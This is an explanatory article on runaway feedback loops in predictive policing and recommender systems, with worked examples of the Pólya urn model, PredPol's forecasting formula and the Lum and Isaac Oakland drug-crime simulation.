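# Runaway feedback loops in predictive policing and recommender systems

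## How a system comes to be judged on data it helped to produce

In machine learning, a feedback loop exists when a system's outputs change the data later used to train or judge it. For example, when police send officers to a district because of a crime forecast, the officers record the offenses they find there, and the next forecast uses those records. When a video site places a clip at the top of a user's page and the user clicks it, the site records the click as evidence of what the user likes. In a runaway feedback loop, a small difference in the records grows until patrols or attention are no longer distributed according to the underlying rates of crime or interest.

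### What these systems predict, and what they record

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, define predictive policing as the task of deciding where to send patrols, given past crime records for a set of regions. This is place-based prediction. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop, also covers person-based prediction, which tries to identify individuals who are likely to commit crimes. The US National Criminal Justice Association describes an example of each. In 2017 the New York Police Department developed algorithms for shootings, burglaries, robberies and several other crime types that helped it assign officers to particular areas. In 2012 Chicago's police began piloting a "heat list" of people they judged to be at high risk of committing gun violence or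 being victims of it.

Police files contain discovered incidents, which an officer was there to observe, and reported incidents, which a resident told the police about. Neither count is the true crime rate, the rate at which crime happens whether or not anyone records it. PredPol, a commercial patrol-forecasting system that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks, uses both kinds of incident. Ensign and colleagues stress that it therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime will happen. The comparison with earthquakes hides this problem because police officers are not everywhere, whereas seismographs are everywhere and pick up an earthquake wherever it strikes, as Haskins observes in an article that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites.

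A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. It predicts a response, such as a click or a purchase, and records what it showed and what the user then did. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a very small recommender system that handles a single video. It estimates the probability that a user will click from one input, the share of similar recommendations the user has clicked on before. If the estimate is above one half, the system shows the video. It then adds the result to its data and refits the model. A real platform has far more inputs, but its users also cannot click on an item that never appeared. The log therefore reflects exposure (which items the system showed) as well as taste.

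### One turn of the cycle

In each cycle, the model makes a prediction, and a person or program allocates patrols or screen space accordingly. Officers or users then produce observations, but only where the allocation allowed them to. Those observations become the record, which the operator uses to retrain the model, check its performance, or both.

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but for some historical reason the police spend 90 days out of every 100 in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues use this split to show that police will then discover nine times as many incidents in A as in B. If a patrol has an even chance of coming across one offense on any day in either district, then after 100 days the files hold, on average, 45 incidents from A and 5 from B. Every entry describes a real offense, but a model fitted to these files will estimate that A has nine times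 as much crime as B.

The outcome then depends on how the department uses the estimates to assign patrols. If it divides its days in proportion to them, A gets 90 days again and the error persists unchanged. If it always patrols the district with the higher estimate, it stops recording incidents in B, so no later observation can correct the mistake. Chance also matters, because real counts vary around their averages. Ensign and colleagues prove that where true rates differ even slightly, a model given only discovered incidents ends up sending all patrols to one district.

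Reports from residents can reduce the distortion. Suppose each district also produces 20 reported incidents per 100 days, regardless of patrols. The department now records 65 incidents in A and 25 in B, so A's share falls from 90 to 72 percent. If the department assigns patrols by the new estimate and retrains on the next 100 days alone, A's share drops to about 62 percent, then 57, and continues toward 50. The loop corrects itself here because the two districts have equal crime rates and residents who are equally willing to report crime. Ensign and colleagues find that when true crime rates differ, reported incidents weaken the distortion but do not remove it.

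### Changing the record and changing the world

In the example so far, patrols changed only what the police knew. But patrols may also deter crime, which has different consequences for anyone judging the forecast.

Suppose that, without extra patrols, A would have 60 burglaries next month and B would have 30, and that the model forecasts exactly this. The police concentrate on A and prevent half of its burglaries, so residents report 30 in each district. Measured against those reports, the forecast for A was wrong by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without the extra patrols. When patrols discover the crimes themselves, a poor forecast can look accurate. If a model wrongly rates A at nine times B's level, the police send nine times as many patrols to A and record nine times as many crimes there, which appears to confirm the forecast.

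Medicine has the same two problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on predictions that influence their own targets, contrasts two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high score triggers follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission, and the review calls this a self-negating loop. The other model estimates the risk of death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, and the review calls this a self-fulfilling loop. The mortality case is worse than the discovery of crime in one respect, because the prediction brings about the event itself and not just a record of it.

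*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes the problem in three steps. A model turns past data X into a forecast, Ŷ = f(X). A policy turns the forecast into an action, A = π(Ŷ). The system then records Y(A), the outcome under that action. The outcome under a different action, or under none, never took place, so no log contains it. A low forecasting error can therefore mean either that the model captured how the process behaves or that the system pushed the process toward the forecast. For example, a shop whose sales stay flat may have steady demand, or it may have volatile demand and a good restocking system.

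Extra patrols usually both reduce offenses and increase the fraction that officers notice, and these effects can cancel. If patrols halve the offenses in a district and double the fraction noticed, the number of discovered offenses stays the same. The balance probably varies by offense. Burglary victims have a reason to call the police, but a drug sale has no obvious person to report it, so counts of drug offenses depend much more on where officers go.

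Recommenders show the same division. In one run of their simulation, Pagan and colleagues assumed that recommending a video raised the chance of a click by 20 percent and not recommending it lowered the chance by as much, without changing the user's interest in the video. The retrained model came to predict clicks accurately, but its estimates of interest drifted until they were about 0.2 too high for the keener of two user groups and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another run, the recommendations changed the interest itself. Users whose interest began above the midpoint saw the video and grew keener, while users below it did not see the video and lost interest, so the population polarized. A model in this second case can estimate users' interests accurately even though its recommendations shaped them.

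### Training data and test data

Developers normally check a model by fitting it to one part of their data and measuring its errors on the rest, the held-out test set. Some experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), for instance, train on two thirds of 100,000 synthetic records and test on the remaining third. This helps detect a model that has merely memorized its examples. The test results indicate how the model will perform in future use only if future cases resemble the held-out ones and the held-out outcomes measure what the developer cares about. Fybish and Susnjak note that supervised learning, the standard method of fitting a model to examples with known outcomes, assumes that the data distribution stays fixed. Once in use, a model that directs police patrols or chooses what users see can itself change that distribution.

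Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets does not reveal a bias that both sets share. If the files from districts A and B are divided at random, both sets will contain about nine incidents in A for every one in B, and a model that predicts nine to one will score well. Holding out the most recent month instead of a random third guards better against ordinary change over time, but if patrols followed the forecast during that month, the model influenced the data used to test it.

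Damage to the training data and damage to the test data call for different remedies. If only the training data are damaged, the model will have errors, but a clean test can expose them. For example, a department could compare the predictions of a model trained on patrol records with a survey that asks residents about the crimes they have experienced. If only the test data are damaged, a sound model may fail its test, as the burglary forecast did. The department may then discard the model or retrain it to expect less crime in A, so patrols leave and the burglaries return. Damage to both is the hardest to notice because the errors in the model match the errors in the test.

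The choice of score can make this worse. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how the fairness of machine-learning systems develops over the long term, simulated police patrols and rated the forecasting system on three measures: the number of incidents discovered, the average daily percentage of incidents discovered, and the number of hotspots predicted correctly. The simulation can compute the percentage because it generates every crime in advance. A real department can count the crimes it discovers but does not know how many it missed. A system that keeps sending officers to one well-patrolled district may do well on that count while gathering no data on the others.

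*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) recommends performance tracking and bias audits throughout a system's working life, not just at deployment. More frequent checks will catch some failures sooner, but they will not catch a shared bias if every check uses the same records, shaped by where police patrol. Xie and colleagues propose that operators store the forecast, model version, policy and action alongside each outcome. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, and they concede that such a log cannot by itself show what would have happened under a different action. An analyst who wants to learn that needs either explicit assumptions about how the process works or some deliberate variation in the actions, such as patrols that do not follow the forecast.

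### Where loops enter, and where they settle

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the learning process that a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
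| Feature | The measured characteristics that the model takes in | Viewing time depends on what the platform chose to show |
| ML model | Which cases join the training or validation data | Police register crime only in the neighborhoods they patrol |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default |

The published version of the classification, which Baumann reprints in the 2025 thesis, covers the examples in 27 papers the team reviewed, many of them about fairness. The five categories overlap in practice, and one lending decision can set off all of them. The classification is useful for policing because it separates discovery, an ML model loop, from deterrence, an individual loop. Pagan and colleagues' individual loops also include a model of inspectors who cannot visit every site. In that model, incidents at a site become rarer the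 more the inspectors visit and more common where nobody checks.

Where a loop enters a system does not by itself determine whether it will run away. Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it dampens one, but a positive loop can level off and a negative one can be unstable. Pagan and colleagues instead examine where the system settles. In their simulation of a feature loop, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2. New clicks gradually replaced the faulty measurements, and after 50,000 steps the bias had disappeared.

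Their sampling loop ended differently. The platform started with 1,000 users, 496 from a group with high average interest in the video and 504 from a group with low interest. Each user who received no recommendation left, and a newcomer, more likely to come from whichever group was then larger, replaced them. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk from 504 users to 89 and stayed there. These rules are crude, since few people leave a platform over one missing recommendation, and the result shows only that such a stable state can exist. But the user base was almost evenly split at the start and the training data contained equal numbers from each group, so checking either at launch would have found nothing to correct.

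## Oakland: a simulation of patrols sent by past drug records

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated where PredPol would have sent police in Oakland, California, to look for drug crime. They worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights abuses. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on old police records and mapped the places it selected. Oakland's police did not run the system or follow its forecasts in the study. The Markup (2021) adds that the study contained none of the predictions PredPol sold to its customers.

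Oakland had considered becoming one of those customers. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, the department's head of research and planning, Tim Birch, persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for the software. He withdrew the request in April 2015, partly because he thought the software could lead to even more disproportionate stops of Black and Hispanic residents.

### The forecasting formula

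Lum and Isaac could test the algorithm because its inventors had published it. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the formula in a report on trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers. (The company, by then called Geolitica, was shutting down in 2023, as reported in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).)

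The algorithm divides an area into boxes 150 meters on a side and computes a forecast for each one:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every crime that police recorded in the box before time t. The symbols mean the following:

- λₙ(t) is the forecast for box n at time t, in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the box's background rate, which does not depend on how recent its crimes are.
- tᵢ is the time of one past crime in the box, so t − tᵢ is the age of that crime in days.
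- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, like the aftershocks of an earthquake.
- ω controls how fast this effect fades. The average wait for an aftershock is 1/ω days.
- e is the constant 2.718…, which makes the effect shrink by the same proportion each day.

If a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or about seven a year, and θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a crime recorded there by the police raises the forecast by θω = 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05. After 10 days the increase has shrunk to 0.011 and the forecast is 0.031. After 30 days it is about 0.0215, almost back where it started. But if the raised forecast brings a patrol to the box on day 10, and the patrol records a second crime, the forecast rises to 0.061, higher than after the first.

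A recorded crime also raises the background rate, which is a smaller but longer-lasting effect. To estimate μₙ, the algorithm takes the box's crimes from the past 365 days, weights each one by the probability that it was not an aftershock, and divides the total by 365. One more isolated crime can therefore raise the rate by as much as 1/365, or about 0.003 crimes per day, until that crime is a year old. Ten extra records could more than double the background rate in this example.

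A box's rank determines whether it gets a patrol. In the trials, officers received a map of the 20 boxes with the highest forecasts. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, PredPol's co-founder Brantingham points out that extra records change nothing for a box that is always on the map, but a few might add a box that usually ranks twenty-first.

The formula has no term for where officers were when they recorded the crimes. A recorded drug offense adds the same amount to the forecast whether police patrol the street every hour or once a month. Mohler and colleagues suggest that later models might include patrol times and locations, though their reason is that patrols in the trials seemed to deter crime.

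### Police records against a health survey

Showing that police records misrepresent crime requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac chose drug offenses because health surveys ask people about their drug use. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* describes the police data as Oakland's reports of drug crime from 2010 and 2011, including incidents that did not lead to an arrest. About 65 percent of the reports concerned possession rather than sale or distribution. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Lum and Isaac used the 2010 reports to forecast crime in 2011 and counted how many days the algorithm flagged each box.

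For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each 150-meter box of the city. They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents built from Census data to resemble the real population of each neighborhood. They then combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which records respondents' recent illicit drug use and demographic characteristics.

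The estimates of drug use and the police records produced very different maps. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), the dissertation that contains the fullest account of the study, describes estimated drug users spread across the whole city. There were more in some places, such as along International Boulevard, mainly because more people lived there. Police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents are nonwhite and have low incomes. *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (Oakland North, 2016) reports about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as in other neighborhoods.

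The algorithm flagged a few boxes, which closely matched the locations in police records. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum wrote that the algorithm would have sent targeted patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods. Black residents would have received targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of targeted policing.

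The formula does not use race, so these disparities came from the locations and dates of the recorded crimes. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum was interested in statistical bias, in which a sample misrepresents what it is supposed to measure. Even with perfect records, patrols would be somewhat concentrated, because an algorithm that may flag only a few boxes will pick those with the most crime, which are often the most crowded. Which boxes the algorithm picked is therefore better evidence of bias than how few it picked.

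In this first experiment, PredPol reproduced a pattern already present in records the police had made without its help, so there was no feedback loop. An ordinary test before deployment, with the algorithm fitted to the 2010 reports and scored on the 2011 reports, would probably have missed the problem because both years shared much the same bias. The health survey exposed the mismatch because its results did not depend on where officers patrolled.

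### Adding crime where the patrols go

In their second experiment, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find additional crime in the boxes the algorithm had flagged. They added that crime to the records the algorithm used for later forecasts, and compared the forecasts with those from the first experiment.

Accounts differ on how much crime they added. Isaac describes a 20 percent chance each day that police would discover additional crime in a targeted box. Mic describes a 20 percent increase in recorded crime. In a box that the algorithm flagged every day for a year, a 20 percent daily chance of one more crime would add about 73 records, however many the box had before. A 20 percent increase would add two records to a box that had ten.

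Lum and Isaac compared the predicted odds of crime in targeted boxes with those in the rest of the city. Isaac reports that these relative odds rose significantly above the baseline, and Mic reports a change of orders of magnitude. The simulation assumed extra discoveries of crime only where the patrols went, and the algorithm treated them as new evidence that crime happened mostly in the boxes it had already flagged.

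Forecasts predictably rise when someone adds crimes to the data, as the worked example above shows with a single box. The experiment shows that PredPol's actual formula, starting from real Oakland records, does not correct for the extra attention. It cannot establish how large the effect would be in practice, because Lum and Isaac chose the discovery rate instead of measuring it. They also did not let the patrols deter anyone. A higher forecast would not necessarily change the next day's patrol map. If the flagged boxes already led the ranking, it would keep them there and make it harder for a neglected box to displace them.

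The loop may also depend on how crime moves around a city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used data from Baltimore and found that bias did not grow in every scenario. Ensign and colleagues built a mathematical model to calculate the long-run result of such a process, and tested it in simulations using Lum and Isaac's data and code.

### Objections and replies

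PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not forecast drug crime. He told Mic that it left out drug offenses because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." Lum and Isaac replied that they had needed a type of crime with an independent measure, and that no measure as good existed for property or violent crime. They also doubted that drug forecasting would stay hypothetical. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published by The Appeal, they note that a federal forecasting contest with $1.2 million in prizes had a category that included drug offenses, and that a team led by a PredPol co-founder won money in the contest. Isaac also cites emails to San Francisco's police from 2012 and 2013, in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offenses the company predicted.

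In his explanation, MacDonald accepts much of Lum and Isaac's argument. If selective enforcement makes drug records unfit for forecasting, a system that used those records would have the problem Lum and Isaac describe. But his objection does limit how far the Oakland numbers apply, since they don't estimate what PredPol did in cities where it forecast burglary and car theft.

MacDonald also told Oakland North that PredPol used crime reports, which he considered more objective than arrests. HRDAG answered that the study had used crime reports too, whether or not they led to an arrest. It added that reports would give a different result from arrests only if the police knew about drug crime equally well in all neighborhoods but made arrests mainly in poor and minority ones.

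That is a good answer for drug crime, where police probably discover most of the recorded incidents themselves, but residents make most burglary reports. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make this point in PredPol's defense in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They write that most place-based systems rely on crimes that the public reports, so any loop would pull patrols toward places where residents are asking for help.

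Reported incidents are also distorted, though the evidence conflicts on the direction. Isaac cites an analysis of US victim surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which nonwhite victims were less likely than white victims to report crimes, while Brantingham cites federal figures showing the reverse. Reporting can also respond to policing. Isaac discusses a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Those figures suggest a much weaker loop than the one for drug offenses, where an officer's presence can create the record directly.

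Another objection is that the comparison map places drug crime where drug users live, although people also use drugs in parks, in clubs and on the street. HRDAG replied that home addresses were a reasonable proxy because research finds that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings, and because possession made up most of the Oakland reports. This reply is weaker for the remaining third or so of the reports, since dealing may well cluster in a few places far from where the buyers live. Even for possession, an officer may find a drug on someone somewhere other than where they use it. These problems could explain part of the gap between the maps, but people would have to travel a great deal for fairly even drug use to produce a 200-fold difference in arrests.

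The study used a survey to estimate the true pattern of drug use. If that estimate is badly wrong, two of the study's conclusions weaken: that Oakland's police records misrepresented where drug crime happened, and that the racial disparity in targeting had no basis in a difference in drug offending.

The rest of the study does not depend on the estimate. Given the same police records, the algorithm would have flagged the same boxes regardless of the survey results, and the racial and income disparities in who lived near those boxes come from population data. The second experiment does not use the survey either. HRDAG argues that even perfectly representative records would become unrepresentative if a department sent patrols by forecast and added what they found. This argument requires patrols to find crime that would otherwise go unrecorded. That is very plausible for drug possession, but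 a department would have to measure how often it happens to predict the size of the effect.

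## The urn model: a proof that patrol shares can run away

Lum and Isaac's simulation used one city's records and a discovery rate they had chosen. Ensign and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any records and any crime rates, so they reduced predictive policing to a problem mathematicians had already studied, repeatedly drawing colored balls from an urn. Their model has one officer and two districts. Patrol shares can run away in this model even though the officer is unbiased and every record is accurate.

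### The officer and the urn

Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease (Renlund, *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, 2010). It starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, so drawing a color makes it more likely to be drawn again. If the first ball is white, the chance of drawing white on the second draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

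In the policing version, each ball is a recorded incident, and its color shows the district where it happened. Every day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the district of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds a ball of the same color. If the urn holds 60 balls for district A and 40 for district B, the officer has a 60 percent chance of patrolling A.

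In its simplest form, the model makes these assumptions:

- The department picks a district at random, in proportion to past records. This is a milder rule than always patrolling the district with the most records.
- It keeps only a count of incidents for each district, and ignores their type, date and exact location.
- An officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate. If A's rate is 11 percent, a visit to A has an 11 percent chance of producing a record.
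- Crime rates stay fixed, so patrols deter nobody.
- Old records never expire, and residents report nothing.

The assumption about discovery is generous to the police because it rules out officers searching harder in one district, or stopping people there for things they would ignore elsewhere. If patrol shares run away in this model, prejudice and careless recording cannot be the cause.

Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime. If districts A and B have true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, A should get λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) of the visits.

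### Equal crime rates

If both districts have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls has no tendency to rise or fall. It moves around at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of a fuller urn. The long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has the starting counts of A and B balls as its two parameters. The crime rate affects how soon the share settles but not its final value.

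Two regions of Oakland in the data had 609 and 379 recorded drug incidents. If crime in the two were equal, the first region's long-run share of patrols would still follow a Beta(609, 379) distribution, with a mean of 609/988, or 61.6 percent, and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. In 95 percent of runs, the share would settle between about 58.6 and 64.7 percent. The correct share, 50 percent, is more than seven standard deviations below the mean, so the department would practically never reach it, however long it collected data.

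Chance affects the long-run shares more when A and B start with fewer records. If A starts with 6 records and B with 4, A's long-run share still averages 60 percent, but B ends up with more than half of the patrols in about one run in four. If each starts with one record, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

The weight of each new record matters in the same way. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, applied the urn to people instead of districts. All of his simulated defendants began with an even chance of a high-risk classification, and each classification changed the chance of the next. Each urn started with one ball of each color. When each assessment added a tenth of a ball, the defendants all stayed fairly close to even odds over 15 assessments. When each added ten balls, most defendants moved toward near-certainty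 of either a high-risk or a low-risk classification. A test at the start would have found no difference between them. Laufer says these results are purely theoretical, and real assessments also respond to what a person does.

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) ran a two-district simulation in *Bias in algorithms* (2022). The districts had equal crime, but one began with 20 percent of the patrols and the other with 80 percent. When patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, as the urn model predicts when the file of past records is large. FRA then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier. After about 40 weeks, the district that began with 80 percent had all the patrols.

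With naive Bayes forecasts, patrol shares ran away even when the two districts had equal crime and started with equal patrols. In ten such runs, five ended with all patrols in one district and five with all patrols in the other. Some took 75 weeks and one took more than 400. Equal crime rates therefore prevent a complete runaway only if the forecasting method, like the proportional urn, does not exaggerate small differences.

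### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose A's crime rate is 11 percent and B's is 10 percent, and the urn starts with 100 balls for each. On the first day the officer is equally likely to visit either district, so the expected number of new balls is 0.055 for A and 0.050 for B. A's expected share of the new balls is 52.4 percent, equal to its share of the crime, so the system is working at this point.

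But as those balls accumulate, the officer goes to A more than half the time, and the next batch of records favors A more strongly. When A's share of the urn is 52.4 percent, its expected share of new balls is 54.8 percent. In general, if A holds a share x of the balls, its share of the expected new ones is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)),

and this is always greater than x unless x is 0 or 1. The new records are always more lopsided than the old ones, so the share has nowhere to rest in between.

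This happens because the crime rate affects the records twice. It determines how many incidents the officer finds on each visit and, through earlier finds, how many visits the district gets. The urn model uses total incidents, but a department that divided incidents by visits would correctly estimate the rates as 11 and 10 percent.

The proof rests on a theorem about the average change in the share. With the notation of the policing model, the function that Renlund uses to describe that change becomes

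f(x) = (λ_A − λ_B) · x(1 − x).

The share can settle only at a value of x where f(x) is zero. If the two crime rates are equal, f is zero everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and the Beta distribution applies. If λ_A is larger, f is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the share climbs to 1 and A ends up with all the patrols. This happens however small the difference in crime rates is and whatever the starting records are, even if the urn began with one ball for A and 1,000 for B.

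Renlund's theorem covers urns that gain a fixed number of balls after each draw of a given color, but an officer sometimes finds a crime and sometimes does not. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, give the same limit for random additions. They had in mind clinical trials, where each color stands for a treatment and good results add balls of that color, so that a growing share of patients receives the better treatment.

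May and Flournoy consider it ethically desirable for the share of patients given the better treatment in a trial to approach 100 percent. The same behavior is a fault in policing because district B still has almost half of the crime after the officer stops going there, whereas nobody loses when doctors abandon an inferior treatment. A department that cared only about finding the most incidents per patrol could defend sending everyone to A, at least while patrols deter nobody and officers do not get in each other's way. But it could not then treat the resulting records as evidence that B has little crime.

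### How soon patrols run away

The limit theorem does not say how long the process takes. The estimates of speed below are the author's own calculations and do not come from Ensign and colleagues. They start from a result of May and Flournoy, who prove that the smaller count grows in line with the larger count raised to the power of the ratio of the rates. At 11 and 10 percent, whenever A's count grows by 1.1 percent, B's grows by about 1 percent. Starting from 100 balls each, the counts a and b therefore follow, on average,

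b ≈ 100 × (a / 100)^(10/11).

| A's share of the records | Total incidents on file (author's calculation) |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 200 |
| 60 percent | 14,000 |
| 67 percent | 307,000 |
| 75 percent | 24 million |
| 90 percent | 3.5 trillion |

Luck in the early draws could easily change the last figure by a factor of five in either direction, but this hardly matters, because a department that discovered 1,000 incidents a day would need more than nine million years to reach 3.5 trillion. The proof is correct, but in this form it is almost no help in predicting what a police force would see when crime rates are this close.

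Adding districts does not change the pace much. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) proves that the combined share of the weaker colors also declines as a power of the number of draws. If the strongest rival's rate is ten elevenths of the leader's, the power is 1/11, and halving the rivals' combined share takes about 2,000 times as many draws.

A larger difference in crime rates makes the runaway much faster, but still too slow to matter on its own. The estimated rates of drug crime in the two Oakland regions are 3.69 and 2.82 a day. If the urn starts with 609 and 379 records and each daily visit produces incidents at those rates, the first region reaches a 90 percent share after about a million incidents, or roughly 770 years.

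Real forecasting systems, however, do not keep every record forever. For example, PredPol's formula gives almost no weight to crimes more than a year old. Discounting old records makes the loop much faster because the total levels off, so each new incident continues to shift the patrol shares about as much as earlier ones did. In an urn that keeps every record, the total keeps growing and each new incident shifts the shares less.

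Suppose each record loses 1 percent of its weight every day. Once the total has leveled off, the ratio of A's records to B's grows exponentially, at a daily rate of about

0.01 × (λ_A − λ_B) / (average discoveries per visit).

At 11 and 10 percent, the ratio grows by a little under 0.1 percent a day, so it doubles roughly every two years. A's share of the records rises from 50 to 90 percent in about six and a half years, instead of millions. Hiring more officers does not change the pace, because they add records to both districts and the total levels off at a higher number.

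Ensign and colleagues simulated their urn for 1,000 days. With the Oakland rates and starting counts, the first region's share would rise over that period from 62 percent to about 70 percent if records never expired, and to about 94 percent if they faded by 1 percent a day. With rates of 11 and 10 percent, an even start and fading records, A's share would reach about 72 percent in the same time. Whether a department would notice a runaway loop within a few years therefore depends at least as much on how its software treats old data as on the gap in crime.

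Forgetting also lets patrol shares run away when crime rates are equal. New records keep shifting the share as much as earlier ones did, so it wanders until one district has practically all the patrols. Each district's chance of ending up with them equals its starting share. With about 200 records in effect at any time, the process would usually take decades, but with only ten it could take a few years.

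Concentrating patrols on the highest-ranked places has a similar effect. In its second simulation, FRA used an earthquake-style model with 25 neighborhoods that all had the same true crime rate. Five of them had higher historical counts, and most patrols went to the top five. FRA assumed that a police visit made a crime five times as likely to be recorded. Within a simulated year, the estimated crime rates had risen in those five neighborhoods and fallen in the others. Even when the historical counts matched real differences in crime, the model exaggerated those differences after a year.

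### Adding reports from residents

Now let residents in each district report incidents at the true crime rate every day, and let the department give reported and discovered incidents equal weight. If A holds a share x of the balls, the expected additions per day are:

- for A, λ_A · x from patrols plus λ_A from residents
- for B, λ_B · (1 − x) from patrols plus λ_B from residents

The share stops moving when the new balls arrive in the same ratio as the old ones:

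x / (1 − x) = λ_A(1 + x) / (λ_B(2 − x)).

Writing k for λ_A / λ_B and rearranging gives (k − 1)x² + 2x − k = 0. If A is the district with more crime, so that k is greater than 1, the solution between 0 and 1 is

x = (√(1 + k(k − 1)) − 1) / (k − 1).

For the Oakland rates, k is 3.69/2.82, or about 1.31, and x is 59.9 percent. The busier region's share of crime is 56.7 percent. The loop still sends that region too many patrols, by about three percentage points, but the starting records no longer matter in the long run.

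The result depends on how much weight the reports carry. Solving the same equation with other weights gives these shares for the busier region:

| Weight of a reported incident, relative to a discovered one | Long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 (discovered incidents only) | 100 percent |
| 0.1 | 78.9 percent |
| 1 | 59.9 percent |
| 10 | 57.0 percent |
| Reported incidents only | 56.7 percent |

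A system that forecasts burglary mainly from residents' reports is near the bottom of the table, and one that forecasts drug possession is near the top. The position of the burglary system supports part of PredPol's defense, but the table also relies on the assumption that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

Suppose the true rates are 11 and 10 percent again, but residents report 5 incidents per 100 days in A and 10 in B. With equal weights, A's share settles at about 35 percent, although A has more crime. In FRA's simulations, the district with slightly less crime also got most of the patrols when its reporting rate was more than double the other's.

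### Discarding some of the discovered incidents

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records before they enter the forecast. The department would discard some discovered incidents, and would do so more often in the district where a patrol was more likely. With two districts, it can keep each incident with a probability equal to the other district's chance of a patrol.

If A gets 90 percent of the visits and both districts have a crime rate of 10 percent, 100 visits produce about nine incidents in A and one in B. The department keeps a tenth of the nine and nine tenths of the one, which leaves 0.9 from each on average. The algebra is as simple for any split. If x is A's chance of a patrol, the expected additions are

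- for A, x · λ_A · (1 − x)
- for B, (1 − x) · λ_B · x

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both lines, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B regardless of where the officer has patrolled. In the long run, A's share of the urn approaches the target, λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). With rates of 11 and 10 percent, A gets 52.4 percent of the patrols instead of all of them.

The method wastes data. In the example with 90 percent of visits in A, the department throws away about eight of every ten incidents it discovers, and it throws away half even when visits are evenly split. A department with many districts could keep each incident with probability p_min / p, where p is the patrol probability of the district in question and p_min is the lowest of any district. If one district gets only one visit in 1,000, hardly any records from the others survive. (An analyst can also keep every record and give it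 a weight instead, a method that recommender systems use more widely.)

Old records also continue to count. The Oakland urn starts with 609 and 379 balls. With the correction applied from the first day, the busier region's share would fall from 61.6 percent to about 58.6 percent after 1,000 daily visits, still about two points above the target of 56.7 percent. The correction keeps new patrols from adding to the bias in the file, but the original bias fades only as new records outnumber the old.

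Discarding records has the advantage of leaving the forecasting software unchanged. Ensign and colleagues treated PredPol as a black box, changed only the incidents that went into it, and simulated 300 one-year runs. With unfiltered records, PredPol kept sending patrols back to the same region. The filter prevented this runaway loop, as it had in the urn. The algebra above applies only to the urn, so the evidence that the filter works for PredPol is the simulation.

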